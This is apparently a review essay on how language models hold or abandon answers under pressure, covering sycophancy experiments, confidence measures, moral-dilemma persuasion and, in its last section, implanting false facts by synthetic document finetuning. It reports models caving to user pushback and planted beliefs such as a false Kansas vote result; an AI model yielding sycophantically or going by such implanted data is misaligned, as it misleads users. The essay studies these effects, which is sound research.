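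Gemma changed 32.5 per cent of its answers when the prompt hid the first answer and 13.1 per cent when the prompt displayed it. With neutral advice, it never changed a displayed answer. Displaying the answer raised its confidence in that answer by about .21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the display gave the model no new information about latitude. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, named for the human tendency to think better of an option after choosing it.

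Two follow-up experiments narrow down the cause. The first tested whether Gemma was just copying whatever answer it found in the prompt. The researchers gave it the easy task of choosing which of two numbers is even, and displayed a wrong answer as if it were the model's own. Gemma changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, but changed its real answers only 8.8 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, the prompt attributed the displayed answer to a different model, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2 per cent of displayed answers and 31.3 per cent of hidden ones. The bias therefore depends on the prompt presenting the answer as the model's own. An ordinary chat always presents a model's earlier answers this way, so a model may stick to an answer in a chat partly because it has already given it.

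With the first answer hidden and neutral advice, the switching rate fell in a straight line as initial confidence rose (R² = 0.93). That figure is for average rates within bands of confidence, so it doesn't mean that confidence explained 93 per cent of the variation in individual answers. The result is also weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because neutral advice gave the model nothing to resist and it was in effect answering the same question twice. If it drew both answers independently, an answer with probability p would change with probability 1 − p, which is also a straight line, though the rescaling of the probabilities would bend it somewhat. The result shows that confident answers are repeatable, which is closer to stability than to resistance.

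Opposing advice is a better test. After receiving it, Gemma changed 85.0 per cent of hidden answers and 39.2 per cent of displayed ones. With the answer hidden, Gemma changed nearly every answer below a certain level of confidence and abruptly began to keep its answers above that level. An S-shaped curve fitted this relation between confidence and changing an answer much better than a straight line did (R² of 0.96 against 0.69).

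A cliff is not irrational in itself. Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability p, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the first answer become

p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a

and they stay better than even as long as p is greater than a. An ideal reasoner would therefore keep the first answer whenever its own confidence exceeded the adviser's accuracy. Gemma needed far more confidence than that:

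| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner switches | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | .50 | .77 |
| 60% | .60 | .92 |
| 70% | .70 | .96 |

The top row is the strangest because an adviser with 50 per cent accuracy on a two-option question is guessing and should have no influence.

When answers were hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had about the right effect (1.10 times). For example, if a model is 80 per cent confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63 per cent. A drop 2.58 times as large would take it to 37 per cent, and the model would change its answer. The ratio for opposing advice was 3.40 in the larger Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 in GPT-4o.

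Displaying an answer protects it from change less consistently across models. OpenAI's o1-preview changed 18.1 per cent of displayed answers and 42.6 per cent of hidden ones. GPT-4o also kept displayed answers more often overall, but under opposing advice it changed 83.8 per cent of them, close to the 87.9 per cent it changed when the answer was hidden.

### Why certain answers still change

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) defines a model's "firmness" on a question as the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one. Probability should predict resistance because a suggestion can replace the model's answer only if it reduces this difference to zero or below. If the model's answer has a probability of .60 and the suggested one .30, firmness is ln(.60/.30), or about 0.7. At .98 against .01, it is about 4.6. A suggestion that reduces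 the difference by 2 would overturn the .60 answer but not the .98 one. If every suggestion reduced the difference by the same amount, firmness would predict resistance perfectly, so its accuracy as a predictor depends on how much the reductions vary.

Experiments that measure certainty by how often a model's repeated answers agree suggest that models are less likely to change answers they are more certain of, but that the size of this effect varies a lot by subject. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each multiple-choice question 100 times (50 times for GPT-5.4). They then had each model choose an answer, suggested a random wrong alternative, and asked whether it wanted to switch. On economics questions, the models switched an average of 37.6 per cent of the time when their repeated answers had disagreed, and 10.1 per cent when those answers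 had all matched. On medical diagnosis questions, the figures were 39.6 and 29.0 per cent.

Some of those answers may have been slightly less certain than they looked, since 100 matching samples are compatible with a probability of .97. But even answers with a probability of .97 should not change that often. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found something similar in eleven frontier models. Pushback had several times more effect when a model was close to the boundary between two answers, but where the effect was largest, about half of it still came from items the model was certain about.

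The relation can even reverse between models, with the more consistent model changing its answers more often. On medical diagnosis, the rates that Guo and colleagues report imply that Gemma 3 27B gave unanimous answers to about nine questions in ten, and Olmo 3.1 32B to about four in ten. Yet Gemma changed its answer on 41.0 per cent of the questions and Olmo on 13.1 per cent. Agreement across samples can help predict which answers a given model will change, but it is a poor guide to which of two models will change its answers more often.

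### Asking a model how sure it is

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, studied models' stated confidence under more persistent pressure. They tested GPT-4o-mini and five models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on yes/no questions about general facts, medical research, and whether a piece of text expresses hate. GPT-4o wrote messages that argued for the wrong answer using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. Each model received up to four of these in a row.

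After every message, the researchers asked the original question again outside the conversation, so that this check would not influence later turns. They allowed only "yes" or "no" and read the answer from the token probabilities. The check is useful because a model may reject an argument in its written reply and then give the answer that the argument supports. Robustness, the percentage of answers that did not change after any of the four messages, averaged 3.5% for Llama 3.2-3B and 71.7% for GPT-4o-mini under the basic appeals.

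In a second version, the models had to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. The researchers thought this might make the answers more robust, because expressing an attitude repeatedly can make people more resistant to changing it. Instead, average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. This is only weak evidence that asking for a score reduces robustness. If the request had no effect and robustness was equally likely to rise or fall in each combination, it would fall in at least 12 about 12 per cent of the time.

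Some of the changes were too large to dismiss. Under the basic appeals, Qwen 2.5-7B's robustness on hateful text dropped from 61.1 to 4.9 per cent, while Mistral 7B's robustness on general facts rose by 36 points. Asking for a score evidently raises or lowers resistance depending on the model and the subject.

Answers with lower stated confidence at the start were more likely to change. Among answers that eventually changed, confidence started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell from round to round until the change. Answers that never changed kept high scores throughout.

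Asking a model for its confidence can make it more likely to change its answers, even though low confidence also predicts which answers will change. The first finding compares conversations with and without the request for a score, while the second compares answers within the conversations that included it. Suppose a model keeps 60 of 100 answers after advice when nobody asks for a score. When somebody does ask, the model gives 50 answers a 5 and keeps 35 of them, and gives the other 50 a 3 and keeps 15. Asking has reduced the number of answers kept from 60 to 50, but the score still predicts well which answers the model keeps.

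The experiment also tested only the effect of asking models to report their certainty. It didn't make any model more certain, so the lower robustness is no evidence that certainty itself weakens answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request may bring out hidden doubts, or that producing a score may interfere with the main task.

Confidence may also have fallen simply because the conversations went on. Tran saw this happen in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the same six models, when the user only repeated a question. But length alone would also have lowered the scores of answers that the models kept through all four messages.

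The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. Huang and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95 per cent probability, which removed 14 per cent of the general questions, 26 per cent of the medical ones and 44 per cent of the items on hateful text. They wanted to exclude answers that changed only because the model was uncertain to begin with. But GPT-4o was not one of the six models they tested. Llama 3.2-3B might have been close to guessing on a question that GPT-4o answered with high probability. If so, its change of answer is weak evidence of whether it would change an answer it was certain of.

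The filter also left out the questions needed to show how resistance varies across the full range of certainty. GPT-4o-mini, the model most closely related to the one that selected the questions, was the most robust of the six, perhaps because it was the most certain from the start.

Confidence scores look even less useful for comparing models. Saadat and Nemzer (2026, *Certainty robustness*) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each first answer, they separately tried three follow-ups: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" and a request for a confidence score from 1 to 100. They added the confidence score if the answer was right, subtracted it if the answer was wrong, and divided the total by 200. The last column of the table shows the result a model would get if it gave a confidence score of 100 every time.

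| Model | Correct at first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" | Confidence result | Result of always saying 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 | +69.0 | +69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 | +42.7 | +33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 | +39.4 | +31.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 | −8.9 | −27.0 |

Saadat and Nemzer take a positive result as a sign that stated confidence matches correctness, and point out that GPT-5.2 and Claude abandoned right answers despite positive results. But the result depends heavily on accuracy. Gemini would have got the same result by reporting complete certainty in every answer, so its resistance can't be attributed to an ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Saadat and Nemzer also don't report whether answers with higher scores survived more often within each model. The kind of pressure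 matters too, since the models most affected by one challenge were not those most affected by the other.

Certainty predicts resistance in language models, but mainly when comparing the same model's answers to different factual questions. The evidence is best for token probability and agreement across samples, which researchers measured before applying any pressure and compared over a wide range. Stated confidence predicted answer changes in Huang and colleagues' conversations, but ratings can cluster at the top of the scale, and asking for them may alter the outcome. None of these experiments measured the same answers in all three ways before challenging them, so it is too early to rank the measures.

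All of this evidence is also correlational. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, came closer to a causal test by altering Gemma 3 27B's internal activations. The model declined to answer less often when they shifted its activations in a direction associated with high confidence, and more often when they shifted them toward low confidence. This result doesn't show whether the shift toward high confidence would also make the model harder to talk out of an answer.

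### Mixed feelings and the step from facts to values

When psychologists made people more certain of their attitudes, the people did not always become more resistant to persuasion. The three experiments in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* supported the amplification hypothesis, which holds that certainty amplifies an attitude's usual effect. Greater certainty made people more resistant if their attitude was one-sided, but less resistant if it was ambivalent. For example, a resident who is sure that she has mixed feelings about a new airport may be quite ready to change her mind when she hears a good argument.

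The factual experiments on models were unlikely to produce this reversal. A city's latitude has no good and bad sides, so there is no ambivalence for certainty to amplify. On a question of value, however, a model might rate frankness with a dying patient highly for its honesty and poorly for its cruelty, and be very confident that the two are closely balanced. If models resemble people in this respect, the more confident the model was in that judgment, the less it would resist advice. To detect the ambivalence, researchers would have to ask about the good and the bad separately, as they do with people, because an even split in the model's answers could also come from guessing.

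Two of the methods that work for facts fail for values. Researchers rescale token probabilities by checking them against right answers, which they don't have for values. Comparing a model with an ideal reasoner fails for the same reason, because an adviser can't be 70 per cent accurate about whether loyalty matters more than fairness. Researchers could still test whether a model is slower to abandon the value to which it gives a higher probability, but not whether it gives criticism too much weight.

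The limited evidence beyond facts gives little reason to assume that results for facts carry over to other kinds of question. Under the basic appeals in Huang and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3-70B had a robustness of 45.3 per cent on general facts, compared with 8.9 per cent for Mistral 7B. Mistral was more robust on hateful text, which calls for social judgement, with 45.5 per cent to Llama's 7.2. The direction of the change in answer may matter too. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), moving AI agents from "yes" to "no" on questions of value took more disagreement from peers than moving them from "no" to "yes", while the two directions were about equal on questions of belief. Researchers would therefore have to test the link between certainty and resistance separately for values, including both those a model endorses and those it rejects.

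## Extremity, distance and resistance in moral dilemmas

A model may be sure of a mild opinion or unsure of an extreme one. A rating scale can separate certainty from extremity, but a yes/no question can't. Wang and Koch (2026) used such a scale in *Beyond Sycophancy* to study how eight models revise their judgements of 78 moral dilemmas. One dilemma asks whether a hospital short of beds should first treat a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three. The models answered from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). The dilemmas have no correct answer, so a change of answer is neither a mistake nor a correction.

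### Two scores from one set of probabilities

For seven of the models, Wang and Koch took the answer distribution from the token probabilities of the digits 1 to 7 and calculated two scores from it. Confidence is the probability of the most likely answer, and extremity is that answer's distance from 4.

Suppose one model gives 7 a probability of .69, 6 a probability of .21 and 5 a probability of .10. Its confidence is .69 and its extremity is 3. Another model gives 5 a probability of .98 and 6 a probability of .02, so its confidence is higher, at .98, but its extremity is only 1. If researchers calculated extremity from the average rating instead, it would partly depend on confidence, because uncertainty about a 7 pulls the average towards the middle.

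Extremity and confidence did not rank the models in the same order. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose 1 or 7 more often than any other model, but its confidence was the lowest, near .69. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a confidence of .98, and Wang and Koch describe its answers as evenly spread over the scale. This description slightly exaggerates the contrast with DeepSeek, because the trial counts in their later analysis imply that Sonnet chose an endpoint in 33 of the 78 dilemmas, whereas an even spread would give about 22. DeepSeek chose an endpoint in 50 and GPT-5.4 in 49, so GPT-5.4 was practically as extreme as DeepSeek, but it was also one of the more confident models. Extremity is clearly no substitute for confidence when comparing models, though a single model might still be more confident in its more extreme answers.

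Sonnet's developer does not provide token probabilities, so Wang and Koch sampled 20 answers instead. Repeated sampling gives an unbiased estimate of each answer's probability, as *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) points out. But the share of the most common answer is biased upwards. For a model split evenly between two answers, that share would average about .59 instead of .50. The bias is small near .98, so it can't explain the gap between Sonnet and DeepSeek.

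Token probabilities represent some models' answers better than others'. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote the rating with the highest probability for at least 95 per cent of items, while OLMo did so for as few as 58 per cent. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) adds that the first token can mislead if a model would naturally begin with words such as "My answer is". Wang and Koch avoided this by requiring a digit first, but this meant they measured answers that the models gave before any written reasoning. The probabilities also vary slightly between identical runs. In an example from *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), the probability of one score was 90 per cent in one run and 82 per cent in another.

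### Nearby and distant views

The main experiment in *Beyond Sycophancy* borrows from social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961. In this theory, people compare a message with their own position. The range of views they find acceptable is their latitude of acceptance, and views further from their position fall into the latitudes of noncommitment and rejection. A more distant message should change an attitude more, until it enters the latitude of rejection and loses its effect. For example, someone who wants a 20 mph speed limit might be persuaded to accept 25 but not be moved at all by an argument for 50.

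Wang and Koch reminded each model of its most likely answer and gave it a short argument, written by GPT-4o, for a position one or more steps away on the scale. In Sonnet, arguments for a position two steps away raised the probability of that position by an average of .39. The gain fell to .11 at three steps and to practically zero from four steps on. At four steps, the probability of Sonnet's original answer still fell by .35, but it went to positions other than the one suggested. The gain shrank with distance in every model except DeepSeek, where it peaked at four steps.

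Distant views also shifted the models' average ratings. In six models, arguments for positions within two steps closed 31 to 50 per cent of the gap between the original average and the suggested position, and arguments for positions four or more steps away closed 7 to 24 per cent. But a smaller share of a longer gap can be a larger movement. GPT-5.4-mini moved about 0.8 of a step for near views (43 per cent of an average gap of 1.8 steps) and about 1.2 steps for distant ones (24 per cent of an average gap of 4.8 steps). Sonnet moved about 0.8 of a step for near views and 0.6 for distant ones.

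Another measure is the average number of steps that probability must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. In GPT-5.4-mini, Phi-4 (a small Microsoft model) and Sonnet, the fitted curves for this measure rise with distance, peak at a distance of four to five steps, and then fall. This pattern is closer to what social judgment theory predicts than the steady decline in the probability of the suggested answer.

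*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) reports a similar peak. Three models were each given an opinion about remote work, scored from −1 to 1, and shown a post by someone with another opinion. The models were most likely to change their opinion when the two opinions were 0.4 to 0.6 apart. At the maximum distance of 2, the probability of a change was only .08 to .24. But these opinions came from the prompt, so the result may only reflect how models portray people who disagree.

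Wang and Koch estimated where each model's latitude of acceptance ends by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. They obtained usable estimates for five models: 2.3 steps for Phi-4, 3.5 for DeepSeek, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 4.1 for Sonnet and 4.5 for GPT-5.4. They conclude that newer models accommodate a wider range of views. However, only two of the five are newer models, and the estimates are highly uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 2.2 to 4.4 for GPT-4o and 3.2 to 4.9 for GPT-5.4.

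### A scale with two ends

Wang and Koch tested whether the effect of distance arises because distant positions are harder to argue for. They had Sonnet rate the persuasiveness, clarity and fit of all 546 arguments without telling it how far each one was from a model's answer. Adjusting for these ratings, and for length and emotional tone, changed the effect of distance by only 3 to 19 per cent. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the arguments for 20 dilemmas five times and tested four models on each version. The effect kept its direction in 19 of the 20 analyses. Both results are evidence against the explanation that arguments for distant positions are worse. However, distance is also tied to extremity, because the scale has fixed endpoints.

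A model that answers 7 can't meet an opposing view one step away. The trial counts imply that "opposing" positions ran from the midpoint to the far end of the scale, which gives each answer a different set of distances:

| Most likely answer | Extremity | Distances of opposing positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 5 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 or 6 | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| 1 or 7 | 3 | 3 to 6 |

The distance equals the extremity of the model's answer plus the number of steps by which the suggested position lies past the midpoint. If a model's answers fell equally often into the three rows, distance and extremity would correlate at .59. Comparing near and distant suggested positions therefore partly means comparing moderate and extreme answers. Adding extremity to a regression doesn't fully solve this problem, because answers that differ in extremity would also have to move to different positions at the same distance.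 At a distance of four, a 7 would have to become a 3, and a 5 would have to become a 1.

Every answer other than 4 is paired with one opposing view three steps away and another four steps away. These two distances therefore involve the same dilemmas, so extremity can't explain a drop from one to the other. From three steps to four, the gain in the suggested answer's probability fell from .11 to almost zero in Sonnet and from .17 to .05 in GPT-5.4. It fell in six of the eight models, while Phi-4 stayed at .09 and DeepSeek rose from .12 to .16.

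However, for a model that answers 1 or 7, the fourth step also crosses the midpoint. An argument three steps away supports the neutral position, and an argument four steps away supports the opposite side. In models that often choose endpoints, most of the breakpoints lie near the fourth step. Phi-4 more often chose 2 or 6, from which the third step crosses the midpoint, and its breakpoint is 2.3. Reluctance to change sides might therefore explain the breakpoints equally well as a latitude of acceptance. Researchers could test this by comparing a move from 7 to 5 with a move from 5 to 3.

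Psychologists had a similar dispute about the latitude of rejection. In *Latitude of Rejection*, Markley argued that its size was an artefact of how extreme a person's own position was. *Comment on Interpretation of latitude of rejection as an 'artifact.'* replied that this critique assumed equal intervals between positions, which the original method did not. The reply helps little here, because counting steps from 1 to 7 does assume equal intervals. In people, at least, extremity does not fully determine involvement, since Sherif, Kelly and colleagues found in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action* that people who took the same position were involved to different degrees.

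### Whose view it is and how many share it

A model's response to a view also depends on who supposedly holds it. In a second experiment, Wang and Koch told models that a position they had not favoured was their own previous answer, the user's answer or another AI's answer. They counted the position as adopted if it became more probable than the model's original choice. GPT-4o adopted 91 per cent of the positions attributed to itself, 44 per cent of those attributed to the user and 17 per cent of those attributed to another AI. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 13, 11 and 8 per cent. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that Gemma sticks to answers that a prompt presents as its own, and GPT-4o evidently does so even with answers it had not favoured.

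GPT-5.4 adopted a position 85 per cent of the time when the prompt told it to "consider" the position and evaluate it carefully, compared with 12 per cent for a false memory, so the false memory was not always the most effective prompt. The model may have treated the "consider" prompt as a request to choose the stated number, in which case it was following an instruction rather than being persuaded.

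Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original answer. Seven models kept between 26 and 47 per cent of the planted positions they had adopted, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86 per cent. Wang and Koch compare this persistence to commitment in people. But the second prompt repeated the line that had introduced the planted position, so the model may have been responding to that line again.

In the third experiment, each of seven models discussed a dilemma with three copies of itself, which argued for assigned positions. The probability of GPT-4o's initial answer ended below .5 in 3 per cent of trials when it had one ally and two opponents, and in 43 per cent when it had three opponents. For Phi-4, the figures were 56 and 90 per cent. People also resist a majority better when they have an ally. Even when peers give no arguments, models differ in how many must disagree before they change an answer. In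 *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answers only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, while a dissenting minority was enough to change GPT-4o-mini's.

Surprisingly, GPT-4o gave up its initial answer more often with three allies (19 per cent of trials) than with one ally and two opponents (3 per cent). Wang and Koch suggest that partial opposition strengthens resistance. Another possible reason is that allies were on the model's side of the scale but did not always give the same answer. If a model answers 5 and its allies argue for 7, it may move to 6, which counts as giving up its answer even though its support has become stronger.

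### Whether extreme answers resist more

The appendix to *Beyond Sycophancy* reports several tests of whether extremity predicts resistance. The table gives the effect of each additional step of extremity. An asterisk marks p < .05. An odds ratio below 1 means that more extreme answers changed less often.

| Model | Gain in suggested answer's probability | Total movement, in scale steps | Odds ratio for changing answer in a group |
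|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +.025 | −0.11 | 0.25* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +.014 | −0.05 | 0.33* |
| Phi-4 | −.022 | −0.41* | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5 | +.081* | +0.30 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | +.061 | −0.10 | 0.24* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −.032 | −0.59* | 0.43* |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | +.018 | −0.68* | 0.30* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −.039 | −0.61* | not tested |

The first two columns come from the distance experiment and hold distance and confidence constant. Extremity hardly affected whether a model adopted the suggested answer, but greater extremity was associated with less total movement in four of the eight models. In the group experiment, it was associated with fewer changes in five of seven models. DeepSeek's odds ratio of 0.33 is large. If 40 per cent of its answers changed at an extremity of 1, about 18 per cent would change at 2 and 7 per cent at 3.

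A further analysis seems to contradict this for DeepSeek. Wang and Koch tested whether extremity changes the effects of distance and opposition. They interpret a positive coefficient in the distance experiment, or a negative one in the group experiment, as showing that extreme answers resist more. DeepSeek's coefficients were −.060 and −.103, both significant, which would mean that its extreme answers resist less in the distance experiment and more in the group experiment.

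This apparent reversal probably comes from the different distances that moderate and extreme answers cover. In most models, the gain in the suggested answer's probability drops steeply over short distances and then levels off. Moderate answers cover distances of 1 to 4, where the curve is steep, and extreme answers cover 3 to 6, where it is flatter. A regression would therefore show a weaker effect of distance for extreme answers, and a positive coefficient, even if extremity had no effect. DeepSeek's curve rises until a distance of about 3.5 steps and then falls, so the same difference in ranges produces a negative coefficient.

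The size of the coefficients fits this explanation. If extremity has no influence, the fitted two-line curves and the trial counts imply coefficients of about −.05 for DeepSeek and +.04 for both Phi-4 and Sonnet. The reported values are −.060, +.044 and +.046, and no other model had a significant coefficient in the distance experiment. This calculation assumes that the regression predicted the probability of the suggested answer and had no term for a curved effect of distance. If the regression was set up this way, these coefficients are not evidence about extremity in either direction.

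DeepSeek's result in the group experiment is more convincing, since the odds ratio shows directly that its extreme answers changed less. Extremity still predicted a smaller loss of probability after Wang and Koch adjusted for the average distance of the other speakers. But the ends of the scale affect this result too, because a 7 can change only by becoming more moderate, while a 5 can change in either direction. More distant speakers also made weaker arguments. Sonnet's average rating of their persuasiveness fell from 3.96 for speakers who shared the model's answer to 2.64 for those six steps away, and only an extreme answer can have an opponent that far away.

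Some evidence doesn't depend on a numbered scale. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), Van Nuenen and Sachdeva altered accounts of personal conflicts and checked whether models still blamed the same people. Verdicts that spread the blame flipped 2.7 times as often as verdicts that concentrated it. This resembles the finding that extreme answers are more stable, but the conflicts themselves may be the cause. An ambiguous conflict could lead a model both to divide the blame and to change its verdict easily, even if moderation itself doesn't weaken the verdict.

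### Moral questions and factual ones

Wang and Koch repeated the distance experiment with factual questions. They wrote 20 questions with two possible answers and kept the 17 that four models answered correctly with reasonable confidence. The right answer was always at 1 or 7. Distance made no reliable difference in three of the models, and Qwen-3.7-Max's answers did not change at all. In GPT-5.4-mini, distance initially had the opposite effect. Wang and Koch conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgement, but acknowledge that 17 questions are few.

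The conclusion is also premature because, if arguments hardly move a model at any distance, near arguments can't move it much more than distant ones. Intermediate positions also make less sense for facts. A 5 is a reasonable answer to a dilemma about hospital beds, but not to the question of whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Harder factual questions, on which the models are less sure, would be a fairer comparison.

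Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, put the same kind of pressure on models answering 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral two-option questions. A note before each question claimed, without giving reasons, that experts or most respondents favoured one option. Under the most strongly worded misleading notes, nine models changed an average of 31.8 per cent of their correct factual answers and 37.1 per cent of the moral answers that matched the benchmark's labels. Kim and Flanigan write that the moral rate was higher in all nine models, but their figures show this for only seven.

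The contrast was larger once Kim and Flanigan took confidence into account. Among answers with a first-token probability above .9, models abandoned 19.3 per cent of the factual ones and 41.2 per cent of the moral ones. Below .5, they abandoned 57.7 per cent of the factual answers and 19.6 per cent of the moral ones. Higher confidence thus went with more resistance for factual answers, as in most of the experiments on facts, but with less for moral answers. Kim and Flanigan call this analysis exploratory. It pools seven models, so the unconfident moral answers may come largely from a model that rarely changes its moral answers.

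The moral questions are also a problem, because the models' initial answers matched the labels 50.3 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. GPT-4o did no better than the others. Kim and Flanigan emphasise that models followed helpful and misleading notes about equally often on moral questions, but followed helpful ones more often on factual questions. But if a model's moral answers are unrelated to the labels, a push towards the label is no different from a push away from it, and the model should follow both kinds of note equally often.

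Other evidence suggests that the type of question matters less. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. They asked eight models to play the poster and judge whether a reply had changed "their" mind. The models were not consistently more resistant or more receptive than the real posters on claims of fact, value or policy. But the views belonged to the posters, so the experiment tested how well models predict people's resistance, not how firmly models hold their own stated values and facts.

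## How deeply models hold implanted facts

Nobody knows how often a given city's latitude appeared in Gemma 3's training data, so nobody can explain why the model holds one answer more firmly than another. Research on people has the same problem. Psychologists can create a new attitude in the laboratory, as Riketta did with his imaginary student, but these attitudes are minutes old and seldom conflict with anything the person already knew. With a language model, researchers can implant a claim that contradicts its earlier training, keep an unaltered copy of the model for comparison, and repeat the procedure with claims of varying plausibility.

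Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied 24 false facts, mostly by implanting them one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They define "belief depth" as how much an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, and judge it by three criteria. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks and reasoning. Robustness is whether the model maintains the fact under scrutiny and challenge. The third criterion is whether the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, resemble those for true statements.

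One of the facts concerns Kansas, where voters in August 2022 rejected an amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights from the state constitution. In the false version, they approved it by 52 to 48 per cent, and a ban on abortion after six weeks took effect immediately.

### Three ways to implant a fact

For each fact, the researchers prepared a detailed description of a world in which it is true. The Kansas description covers rural turnout, campaign messages and the reaction in other states. They then tried three ways of getting the model to adopt the fact.

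Prompting leaves the network unchanged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that a model reads before the conversation starts), making each as convincing as it could, and the researchers used the most effective one.

Direct editing changes a small part of the network's weights. The study used AlphaEdit, which treats a layer of the network as a lookup table and changes the entry for one subject, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. This works well for facts that fit into a short sentence. The Kansas story has to be split into many sentences, and one such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't specify which amendment. Adding that context makes the sentence longer and the edit less precise.

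Synthetic document finetuning trains the model further on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks consistent with the false fact. The researchers generated 40,000 documents per fact, about 20 million tokens, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages.

They sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
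| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data end | 5 | Kansas voters approved the amendment |
| Event after the model's training data end | 5 | A president abandoned his new tariffs within days |

How plausible the original model found a false fact predicted finetuning success well only when researchers measured plausibility indirectly. The model's own plausibility ratings from 1 to 10 predicted success weakly. The probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted success much better, with an r² near 0.6 for most outcomes. Psychologists would call the rating a meta-attitudinal measure and the probability an operative one, and here too the two are not interchangeable. However, where the outcome was also a multiple-choice test, method variance from the shared format may explain part of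 the better prediction.

### Acting on a fact

The three tests of generality all use the fact indirectly. The first is a task for which the fact matters, such as writing code for a smart oven. The second is a question about a consequence of the fact, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. The third is a rough estimate of a quantity several steps removed from the fact, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at 450°F. For Kansas, the quantity might be how many residents travel to another state for an abortion each year.

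Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response matched the false or the true version of the fact, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses. Prompting and finetuning both led Llama to use most of the implanted facts in all three tests, although egregious facts had less effect on the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to make Llama use the implanted facts.

How widely the model applied an implanted fact depended on how varied the training documents were. When the researchers trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of one description instead of 40,000 varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Direct questions are therefore a poor test of how widely a model will apply a fact.

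### Defending a fact

The researchers tested robustness by challenging the models in several ways, and they print the responses for the Kansas amendment. In one test, the system prompt included the sentence "You were just finetuned on something false" and an instruction to answer according to what the model actually believed. The prompted model replied that voters had rejected the amendment, while the finetuned model replied that they had passed it by 52 to 48 per cent.

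In another test, the model was shown its own earlier answer, told that it came from a different model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model corrected the stated result of the vote. The finetuned model made a confused remark about the six-week ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. In the last test, a four-turn debate, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the implanted fact. The prompted model ended by apologising and calling its own account "problematic", while the finetuned model kept finding explanations for the supposed contradictions.

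Results for the other facts were similar. Finetuned facts, except egregious ones, survived most challenges, but prompted facts often did not survive. Yet both kinds had influenced how the model did tasks and made estimates, so a fact can affect a model's behavior even if it doesn't hold up when challenged. Testing only whether the model acted on a fact would have made prompting and finetuning look almost equally effective.

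The challenges were not equally hard for the two models, though. A prompted model still has the true fact in its weights, and an instruction to ignore what it was taught lets it drop the system prompt, whereas a finetuned model has no unaltered weights to fall back on. The debates also differed because Claude adapted its arguments to each reply. It suggested to the prompted model that the true outcome might have been different. In the printed debate with the finetuned model, it argued that 52 to 48 was too narrow a margin for such swift changes, but never said that the amendment had failed.

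A fairer test compares implanted facts with genuine knowledge under the same pressure. The researchers made it look as though the model had searched the web and found a detailed account of the true version, which greatly weakened the finetuned facts. But the original model abandoned the truth about as often, for most kinds of fact, when the search returned the false version. Implanted facts resisted this evidence about as poorly as real knowledge did.

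Reasoning before answering did little to change the model's position on implanted facts. The researchers finetuned Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on six such facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position during its reasoning at most 10 per cent of the time. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes and still settled on the implanted figure of 450°F. The researchers suspect that reasoning training does not reward models for questioning what they firmly hold, though later training could change this.

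### One fact, two answers

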